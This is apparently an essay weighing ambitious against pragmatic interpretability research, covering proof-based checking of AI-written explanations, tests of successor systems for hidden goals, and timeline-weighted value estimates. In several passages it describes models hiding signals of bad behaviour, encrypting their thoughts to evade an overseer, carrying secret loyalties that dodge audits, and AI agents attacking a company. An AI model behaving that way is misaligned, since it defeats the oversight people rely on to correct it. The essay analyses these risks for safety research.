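### What people should do first

If AI will later do part of the work 20 times faster, a year spent on that part now saves only about 18 days, while a year spent on the part that AI can't accelerate saves a full year. This makes labelling more features by hand harder to justify, and favours defining a good explanation, turning that definition into a score that is hard to game, and building test networks whose mechanisms are known. Researchers could keep some solutions unpublished so that future models can't memorise them. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* also recommends writing research proposals in advance and giving safety researchers privileged access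 to AI tools.

But people can't easily develop good definitions without doing experiments. Goodfire thinks that knowing when to give up on an idea, or when a result is too good to be true, depends on intuition that researchers build through experience. They will need that intuition to judge what AI researchers produce. It's also hard to predict which tasks AI will take over. Before Kirgis and colleagues ran their experiments, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, and the agents fixed all but one. Someone who now gives up every kind of work that looks easy to automate could easily give up the wrong kinds.

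## Using mechanistic understanding to verify AI after transformative AI arrives

If AI does most of the reverse-engineering, people may not understand frontier models until after the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. That would be too late to help with the first such systems, but people would still have to decide whether to trust their successors. They might not need to read AI's explanations or take them on trust, because a small, trusted program could check the explanations against a network's weights. Researchers have made such checks work on very small networks, but not yet on language models.

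### Decisions that would still be open

Developers will probably keep replacing transformative AI systems with better ones, and the older systems may do much of the designing and testing of their successors. Someone then has to decide whether each successor should replace the current system. People may also hand over authority gradually. For example, a company might let AI write its software for years before anyone considers letting a similar system run a power grid. Before each step, people have a chance to check the system for hidden goals.

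Verification should include checking for hidden loyalties, where a system secretly serves a particular person or group. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that behavioural tests revealed very little about such a loyalty unless the auditors already knew whom the model served.

Rival countries may also want evidence about each other's systems. Sharing a system's weights would give the system away, and would prove little unless inspectors could work out what the weights do. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose secure hardware that checks proofs before allowing an action. These include zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. In principle, a country could use one to show that its system had passed an agreed check while keeping the weights secret.

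### Using an explanation without trusting it

The process would have four steps:

1. People state precisely what they want to know, such as whether a network gives the right answer on at least 95% of inputs.
2. An AI system studies the weights and writes an explanation in a format that a program can read.
3. A checker, which is a short program that people trust, reads the weights and the explanation and calculates a guarantee.
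4. People rely on the guarantee, after confirming that the weights they checked are the ones in use.

The checker must never return a guarantee stronger than what is true, even if the explanation is deliberately false. A bad explanation can then produce only a weak guarantee.

For example, the ten-weight network finds the position of the smaller of two numbers by subtracting one from the other. With inputs 3 and 5, an ideal version gives the right position a score of 2 and the wrong one −2, a lead of 4. If the checker calculates that the trained network's messier weights can change this lead by at most 0.5, the trained network must also be right. If the explanation were instead that the network adds the two numbers, the ideal network would differ too much from the trained one for the checker to guarantee anything.

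### Proving a small transformer's accuracy

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of how small transformers work to prove that they reach at least a certain accuracy. Each transformer received a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. The 151 models they trained were right, on average, on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists.

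The models have one attention head and no MLP layers. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. With the list 12, 40, 41, 7, the head therefore gives about 77% of its attention to 41 and 23% to 40, and the model outputs 41. Even with 40, 40, 40, 41, the largest number gets 53%.

A proof here is a calculation on the weights, plus an argument that the result can never exceed the model's real accuracy. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation, and compared 102 ways of doing it. Three of them show the tradeoff:

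| Proof | How it works | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Runs the model on every list | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Checks only lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Uses nearly the whole explanation and handles many cases together | 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof works because attention produces a weighted average. If neither 12 nor 40 on its own can make the model answer something other than 41, a mixture of them can't either. The proof can therefore skip 12, 40, 41, 7 once it has covered simpler lists such as 12, 12, 41, 7 and 40, 40, 41, 7. This saves even more work on longer lists. With ten numbers, brute force would have to run the model on about a billion billion lists, while the paper's formula implies that the cubic proof would need only about six times as much computation as it does with four.

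The sub-cubic proof is shorter still, but it assumes the worst case for more of the calculation. Its 70.2% is a lower bound on accuracy, so the models may also be right on the other lists even though the proof can't show it.

Suppose two parts of a calculation both depend on the last number in the list. One adds 10 if the number is even and subtracts 10 if it's odd, and the other does the opposite, so they always cancel. Taking the worst case of each part separately gives a total of −20, as if the number could be odd and even at once. Gross and colleagues reduced this kind of underestimate by moving the predictable part of one term into the other. Without this step, their sub-cubic proof guaranteed only 34.9% accuracy.

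### Why unexplained noise blocks larger proofs

Attention in these models depends on the product of several weight matrices. The researchers could replace that product with one simple pattern and lose little. They also tried simplifying each matrix separately, which would have made the proof shorter, but they didn't know how the small errors would combine, so they had to assume the worst case. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed nothing.

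The same thing could happen with any large number of small errors. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points, and 100 unexplained parts each move the lead up or down by 0.1 at random. Together they typically move it by about 1, so the network is almost always right. In the worst case they move it by 10, so a proof can't rule out a wrong answer. With 10,000 such parts, each moving the lead by 0.01, the typical change is still 1, but the worst case is 100.

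A language model has far more parts than this, and errors in one layer feed into the next. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors don't build up. They suggest settling for guarantees about typical cases. ARC, which funded their work, has also pursued this approach. Such a guarantee would be weaker because it would assume the unexplained errors are as harmless as random ones.

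### Catching a wrong explanation

A later experiment came closer to the four-step process, because the checker received the explanation separately from the weights. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied 100 small networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Five objects have 120 possible orders, so there are 14,400 pairs to combine. Two earlier teams had explained such networks differently, and Wu and colleagues proposed a third explanation that accounted for both teams' observations.

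Their checker uses the explanation to build an ideal network, which is so symmetrical that a single run shows how far the right answer leads on every pair. The checker then calculates an upper bound on how much the real network can differ from the ideal one, and counts the pairs on which the lead is larger than this bound. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for running every pair.

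The checker guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks and guaranteed nothing for about half. The researchers investigated these failures and found that many of the networks did not work as the researchers had thought. One of the earlier explanations produced no guarantee for any network. Experiments that changed the network's internals had seemed to support that explanation, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from a network for which the explanation couldn't be true.

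This makes proofs attractive for judging explanations written by AI. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes them as a test of both accuracy and simplicity that works for any explanation of a network's mechanism. But a weak guarantee doesn't show that an explanation is false, since someone may have turned a good explanation into a clumsy proof.

A highly accurate model can also be disloyal. A guarantee of 99.9% accuracy on the 16.8 million lists allows nearly 17,000 wrong answers, and a hidden loyalty might need to affect only one. Gross and colleagues' approach applies to any measure of performance that can be defined exactly, but nobody has defined loyalty that way.

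### Turning networks into programs

Tegmark and Omohundro propose replacing the neural network with ordinary code. AI would discover how to do a task, and other AI tools would turn that knowledge into code with a proof that the code meets a specification. Hardware would refuse to run code without a valid proof. People would keep control of the specification, with help from AI. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful systems people eventually deploy this way will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify.

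The central argument is that even a superintelligent AI can't prove a false theorem, and that cheap, reliable machines can check proofs. An untrusted AI could therefore write both the code and the proof that it meets the specification. Code extracted from a network also wouldn't need to do the task the way the network did, as long as the proof holds.

The specification is the hard part. It's fairly easy to state that nobody should get into a computer without valid credentials. But Tegmark and Omohundro also want machines that make DNA to require a proof of safety, which would presumably need a formal model of what harms people, and the proof wouldn't cover any harm the model left out.

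Extracting code from a network is also hard. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translates small transformers into a programming language designed to mirror how transformers work. The translation is exact if one of the network's operations is simple enough, but the program's length grows exponentially with the number of layers. A program for a network with GPT-2 small's 12 layers and 12 heads per layer would need nearly 50 trillion variables, while GPT-2 small itself has about 124 million weights.

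Huang and colleagues remove the parts of a model that barely affect its output. In small models trained on simple tasks, this often leaves a short program, such as one that counts brackets. They accept a program if it matches the model on at least 90% of inputs. That threshold is good enough for learning how the model works, but much too loose for ruling out rare behaviour. The method fails on models that can't handle longer inputs than they saw in training, perhaps because those models don't use a simple algorithm. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces a new kind of transformer designed to make extraction easier, because superposition makes it hard in ordinary transformers.

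In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had an AI write explanations of attention heads in existing language models. They showed Claude Sonnet 4 which tokens each head attended to in sample texts and asked for a Python program that would reproduce the pattern. Programs for all 1,664 heads in four models cost about $150. The researchers then replaced the heads' attention patterns with the programs' output, starting with the best matches. Replacing the patterns of a quarter of the heads raised perplexity (a measure of a model's uncertainty about the next token) by as little as 16% on average. Programs of the wrong type raised it by over 1,000% by the time 5–10% of heads had been replaced.

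This test of AI-written explanations is direct and takes few resources, but it is less impressive than it sounds. In one model, deleting the first quarter of the heads did about as little harm as replacing them with programs, so the heads that were easiest to explain may have contributed little to the model's performance. The programs also reproduce only a head's attention pattern, and leave out what information the head copies and everything the MLP layers do.

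### Formal checks on language models

Researchers often study a language model through a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, so they need to know how far these can depart from the model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved limits on this gap, mainly for GPT-2, one layer at a time. For each sentence, they defined a region of activations that included versions of the sentence with words replaced by synonyms, and calculated the largest possible gap in that region.

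The gap grew in later layers, arguably until the features no longer gave a meaningful interpretation. Searches for bad cases also found larger gaps there, so the proofs' worst-case assumptions don't fully explain the growth. Ladner and Althoff then retrained a sparse autoencoder for layer 6 to keep the gap small, which reduced the proven limit on it by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20. This may be largely due to GPT-2 itself, because replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases.

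Ladner and Althoff hope to combine their guarantees for individual layers into a proof about the whole model. This works if everything one layer can output falls inside the region they have checked for the next. So far the checked regions are too small, by a factor of about five at layer 6. Even with such a proof, the sparse autoencoders might lack a feature for something unsafe.

### What could make late verification useless

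The most dangerous period may be over before any of these tools work. Verifying a system doesn't remove authority that people have already given it, and the result is unreliable if an untrusted system controls the computers that run the checker. Late verification therefore helps only if people can still refuse to deploy a system that fails. This is a reason to build the checker and secure its hardware early, even if explanations of the networks come much later.

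The explanations may also be far too large for anyone to read. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the field depends on the unproved conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise. Verification depends on it less, because people need to understand only the claim and the checker. But the proof still has to be short enough for a computer to check. A language model with 50,000 tokens to choose from has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token inputs, too many to test one by one, so a proof needs an explanation that covers huge numbers of inputs at once.

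Current methods could easily be obsolete by then. Huang and colleagues' method assumes an older way of recording word order that most modern language models don't use, and Gross and colleagues' shortcuts relied on the model having a single layer of attention. The rule that a guarantee must hold even if the explanation is false doesn't depend on the type of network, so it should last longer. Models may also come to hide what a particular check measures, which is a good reason not to rely on just one.

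### Which uses need a complete explanation

Some of the most valuable uses don't require complete understanding of the network:

| Use | What people have to show | Is complete understanding needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Exposing a hidden loyalty | One mechanism that serves it | No |
| Guaranteeing accuracy on a defined task | Unexplained parts can't change too many answers | No, if their effect is small enough |
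| Confirming that a rival is using the system it let others inspect | The weights are the same | No |
| Replacing a network with a program | The program meets its specification | Not of the network |
| Ruling out hidden goals before granting broad authority | Nothing in the network serves such a goal on any input | Yes, or nearly |

The last use is the hardest, because it means proving that something is absent. People could sometimes avoid this proof by checking a system's actions instead of its weights. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that people could require even an AI nobody understands to prove that each action it recommends is safe. If a system controls the valves in a chemical plant, for example, a separate program could block any command that might raise the pressure above a set limit. This wouldn't work for a system that advises a president, because nobody can write an exact rule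 for honest political advice. Complete understanding would be most valuable for systems like that.

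## How much to stake on a long-term bet when timelines may be short

Complete understanding of frontier models would be worth a great deal, but it may come too late. If transformative AI arrives in 2029, one more researcher on ambitious reverse-engineering will probably make almost no difference to whether people understand it in time. If it arrives in 2045, the same researcher could matter much more. One way to weigh these possibilities is to estimate the expected value of one more year of research:

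value = sum over arrival dates of (chance of that date × added chance of success by then × value of success) + by-products + later uses

The added chance of success is how much one person's year of work raises the probability that people understand frontier models in time. By-products are the tools and findings produced along the way, and later uses are the benefits of understanding that comes only after transformative AI. Nobody can measure most of these quantities, but rough estimates help show which disagreements affect the decision.

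### Forecasts that differ by decades

Forecasters disagree about when advanced AI will arrive partly because they are predicting different things.

| Forecaster, 2026 | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April | Automated Coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April | Automated Coder | Median mid-2030 |
| Halstead, August | Automated Coder, if nobody slows AI down | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
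| Hassabis, October | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May | AI that beats top professionals in all mainly non-physical jobs | About 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 |

The first two forecasts come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An Automated Coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Over three months, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland both moved their dates about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI agents improved at coding faster than the two forecasters had expected.

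In August the AI Futures Project reported slightly shorter timelines and a new preferred method, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. In a simple version with Kokotajlo's estimates, AI currently makes programmers twice as fast, the gain over normal speed doubles every five months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to 20 times normal speed. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in spring 2028. If programmers are only 1.2 times as fast today, the date moves to spring 2029. If they are twice as fast but the gain doubles every ten months, it moves to early 2030.

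The August forecasts are conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. A forecast of what will actually happen should shift some probability to later dates, because governments or companies may slow development.

The slowest forecast is from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100. If that does happen, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The rough figures in the table are these conditional probabilities multiplied by 80%. Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, gave a median of 2047.

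An Automated Coder could exist years before AI meets this definition, so the forecasts conflict less than they appear to. The relevant deadline is when people have to decide whether to trust AI with most of the important work, and neither milestone matches it exactly. If AI companies hand their research over to an Automated Coder as soon as they have one, the earlier dates are the better guide.

Recent experience also favours forecasters who expected faster progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. In the Forecasting Research Institute's own survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would manage software tasks of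 up to 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. These results are a good reason to distrust the experts' near-term forecasts, but 18 months of data is weak evidence about whether 2050 is right.

Company leaders have also repeatedly changed their AGI forecasts. Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). By October 2026 he expected it in two to three years. He has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously.

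Some people now expect even less time. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also reports that ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. But 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, concludes that none is especially reliable, so they neither establish that AGI will arrive soon nor rule it out.

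### A worked example with three dates

Suppose, as in the earlier illustration of by-products, that a year of pragmatic work is worth ten units and a year of ambitious work yields by-products worth six. Suppose also that understanding frontier models before transformative AI arrives is worth 200,000 units, the same as 20,000 years of pragmatic work, and that possible later uses add one unit. These numbers and the added chances of success in the table below are invented. The chances of each date loosely follow Halstead's forecast in the fast case and the Forecasting Research Institute's in the slow one.

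| Transformative AI arrives | Added chance of success by then | Chance of date, fast | Expected units, fast | Chance of date, slow | Expected units, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 1 in a million | 60% | 0.12 | 5% | 0.01 |
| 2034 | 10 in a million | 20% | 0.40 | 15% | 0.30 |
| 2045 | 40 in a million | 20% | 1.60 | 80% | 6.40 |
| By-products | | | 6.00 | | 6.00 |
| Later uses | | | 1.00 | | 1.00 |
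| Total | | | 9.12 | | 13.71 |

At forty in a million per year of research, 1,000 years of research would add four percentage points. Ambitious work is worth slightly less than the ten units from pragmatic work under the fast forecast, and considerably more under the slow one. In both cases, most of the value of success comes from the 2045 scenario, even though that scenario has only a 20% chance under the fast forecast.

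Changing any one of several inputs would make the two kinds of work equal under the fast forecast:

| Input | In the example | Needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| By-products | 6 units | 6.9 units |
| Chance of arrival in 2045 | 20% | 32% |
| Value of success | 200,000 units | 283,000 units |
| Added chance of success by 2029 | 1 in a million | 8.3 in a million |

People who agree about timelines can still reach opposite conclusions if they disagree slightly about the research's by-products. The chance of success by 2029 would have to rise about eightfold to change the conclusion. AI labour might achieve that, but human researchers alone probably couldn't.

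The value of success deserves more suspicion than any other input, because anyone can justify almost any project by assuming a large enough payoff. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* ends with Gao's argument that research is about making big bets with big payoffs, and that the payoff here is hard to beat. Gao may be right about the payoff, but its size doesn't make success more likely.

A slowdown would also strengthen the case for ambitious work. If there is a one-in-five chance that companies or governments delay a 2029 arrival to 2045, 12 percentage points move from the first row to the third. The total for ambitious work rises to 10.06, just above the total for pragmatic work. A slowdown is plausible, since OpenAI slowed its most advanced training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. But the delay would have to last for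 years to matter much here.

If complete understanding is impossible, the added chances of success and the later uses are zero, leaving only six units of by-products whenever transformative AI arrives. Longer timelines are therefore a reason to change your mind if you think the goal would take 15 years, but not if you think it is unattainable, as one commenter under Gao's essay does.

### Why keep a slow bet alive

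Another commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* makes several of the main arguments for continuing. One, described earlier, is that methods that optimise against a signal of bad behaviour will reach a ceiling because models learn to hide the signal, while deep understanding could go further and might be harder to evade. Developers can slow the hiding by using the signal only to choose between training methods, rather than training the model against it directly.

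The commenter thinks there may be enough time for the bet to pay off, since transformative AI could plausibly be more than a few years away and AI could do much of the work. Work done now could help prepare for that. The commenter seems to disagree with the sceptics mainly about whether work that might take ten years to lead anywhere counts as promising, and much less about how good today's research is.

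A reply to this comment argues that the danger is even greater. In the worst case, a model might encrypt its thoughts so that an overseer could not see them, and pass every test until it was too late. Complete understanding might help, because the network must contain some mechanism that decodes the thoughts for the model to use. But that mechanism could be extremely hard to find, and nobody has shown that reverse-engineering would work against a model that is good at hiding.

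If pragmatic methods have a low ceiling, their value should fall as models become more capable. If a year of pragmatic work is worth only four units in the 2045 scenario, instead of ten, its average value under the fast forecast falls to 8.8, below the 9.12 for ambitious work. However, the by-products of ambitious work are often tools of the same kind. If they lose the same share of their value, the ambitious total falls to 8.4, and pragmatic work is slightly better again. The ceiling argument therefore depends mainly on what complete or nearly complete understanding would add, and much less on steering vectors and other tools produced along the way.

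Another reason to continue is that rebuilding expertise takes time. If everyone stopped now and it became clear in 2030 that transformative AI was still 15 years away, new researchers would have to relearn which ideas had failed and why. Under the fast forecast, a person doing ambitious work gives up about 0.9 units a year compared with pragmatic work, so keeping 20 people on it for four years means giving up about 70 units. That loss is justified if their retained expertise raises the chance of success by 2045 by about 0.18 percentage points, on top of anything they discover in the meantime.

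Stopping would probably do less damage to this field than to one whose researchers leave altogether. Researchers who switch to pragmatic interpretability still work with activations and test explanations of what models do, so many could switch back. They would be more likely to lose skills that pragmatic projects seldom need, such as explaining every neuron in a small network.

### Whether to plan for the short timelines

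Nanda gives extra weight to scenarios in which AGI arrives within two to five years because he considers them "the most important possibilities to influence". He adds that they are some of the easiest to study, because if dangerous models arrive soon, today's models are better stand-ins for them.

Suppose everything achieved by 2029 counts double if transformative AI arrives that year. Under the fast forecast, pragmatic work is then worth 16 units and ambitious work about 12.8, so pragmatic work's lead grows from 0.9 units to 3.2. Most of ambitious work's gain comes from its by-products, because the work itself is so unlikely to succeed by 2029.

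But researchers may not be able to do much about a scenario, even if it's extremely important. Zvi writes that he hasn't seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027. If the same is true of 2029, and neither kind of work would help, only the later dates should affect the choice. Pragmatic work is then worth 4 units and ambitious work 4.4, even without later uses. So two people who both expect AI in 2029 could reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about whether interpretability can still help by then.

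Zvi advises having plans for both short and long timelines. He calls a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, but also if it assumes that everything important will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. One researcher can hardly meet both conditions, but a field can if different people prepare for different dates.

The other main counterargument is that ambitious reverse-engineering may already have enough people, in which case a new person would add less than the current average. Nanda suspects that curiosity-driven science in general has enough people, but can't tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering does. The number of people who say they hope to understand networks completely may be a poor guide to how many work on it.

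### Who works on what

Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that just 30 to 60 full-time equivalents work on pragmatic interpretability. The estimate is only a rough guide to how the field divides its effort, because the review's list of names also includes Sharkey and the philosopher David Chalmers. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic had five people in late 2025, according to Nanda.

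Axios reported in September 2026 that every frontier laboratory now has a team that tries to find out what its own AI is doing. Google DeepMind's team mostly works on pragmatic problems, OpenAI's includes people working on sparse models, and Anthropic's does both model audits and circuit tracing. A commenter told Gao it was very good that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were pursuing complementary approaches, as long as both keep publishing. Gao's essay, however, isn't a statement of OpenAI's strategy.

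Demand inside the companies seems to be growing, but mainly for help with immediate problems. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September that auditing was "starting to get really hard" and that keeping up would require new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability. A company under this pressure has a good reason to assign its next researcher to audits.

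Outside the large laboratories, ARC studies tiny networks, and Goodfire sells interpretability to customers while doing longer-term research. Goodfire's *on optimism for interpretability* argues that people can learn to build understandable frontier systems before superintelligence is widely used. Another commenter under Gao's essay proposed a laboratory that would fully understand one-layer models before moving on to two layers, then four. This could produce very reliable knowledge, but this kind of plan suffers most if timelines are short.

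Governments could fund some of this work. In *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy fellow proposes that the United States make interpretability a strategic research priority. Congress would fund it through agencies such as DARPA and the National Science Foundation, using grants, prizes and tax credits. Federal agencies would also favour interpretable systems when they buy AI. The memo treats this as urgent because human-level AI could arrive as early as 2027, before interpretability matures on Amodei's timetable.

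Public money is unlikely to close that gap, because the government has to set a priority, get a budget through Congress and award grants, so researchers might not start until a couple of years after the decision. That delay matters less for work meant to pay off in the 2030s or 2040s, which companies also have less reason to fund. So there is a decent case for governments to fund ambitious work even if AI companies should concentrate on pragmatic work. The memo doesn't make this distinction, and several of its examples, such as editing outdated facts and blocking jailbreaks, are closer to pragmatic work.

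### The next researcher and the whole field

Even if the next researcher should do pragmatic work, some people may still be right to do ambitious work. Suppose 100 people do ambitious work, and the amount one more person adds to the chance of success is inversely proportional to the number already there. Under the fast forecast, success contributes 2.12 units to the value of another year's work. That figure rises as people leave, reaching the three units needed to match pragmatic work when 71 remain. In this example, the next researcher should choose pragmatic work and 29 of the 100 should switch to it, but the other 71 should stay. If pragmatic work also becomes less valuable as more people join, fewer than 29 should switch.

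Under the slow forecast, success contributes 6.71 units, so the next researcher should choose ambitious work. That would remain true until the number of people doing it had more than doubled. How many people should work on it therefore depends heavily on timelines, but only a very pessimistic view of the research would justify having none.

Researchers also differ in what they are good at. With the fast forecast, a researcher who is 10% more productive at ambitious work than at pragmatic work should choose ambitious work. If the by-products of ambitious work were worth only two units instead of six, the researcher would have to be almost twice as productive at it to justify that choice. A mathematician who wants to prove things about small networks might meet even that standard. Someone with early access to a new frontier model probably wouldn't, since few other people can study that model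 before its release.
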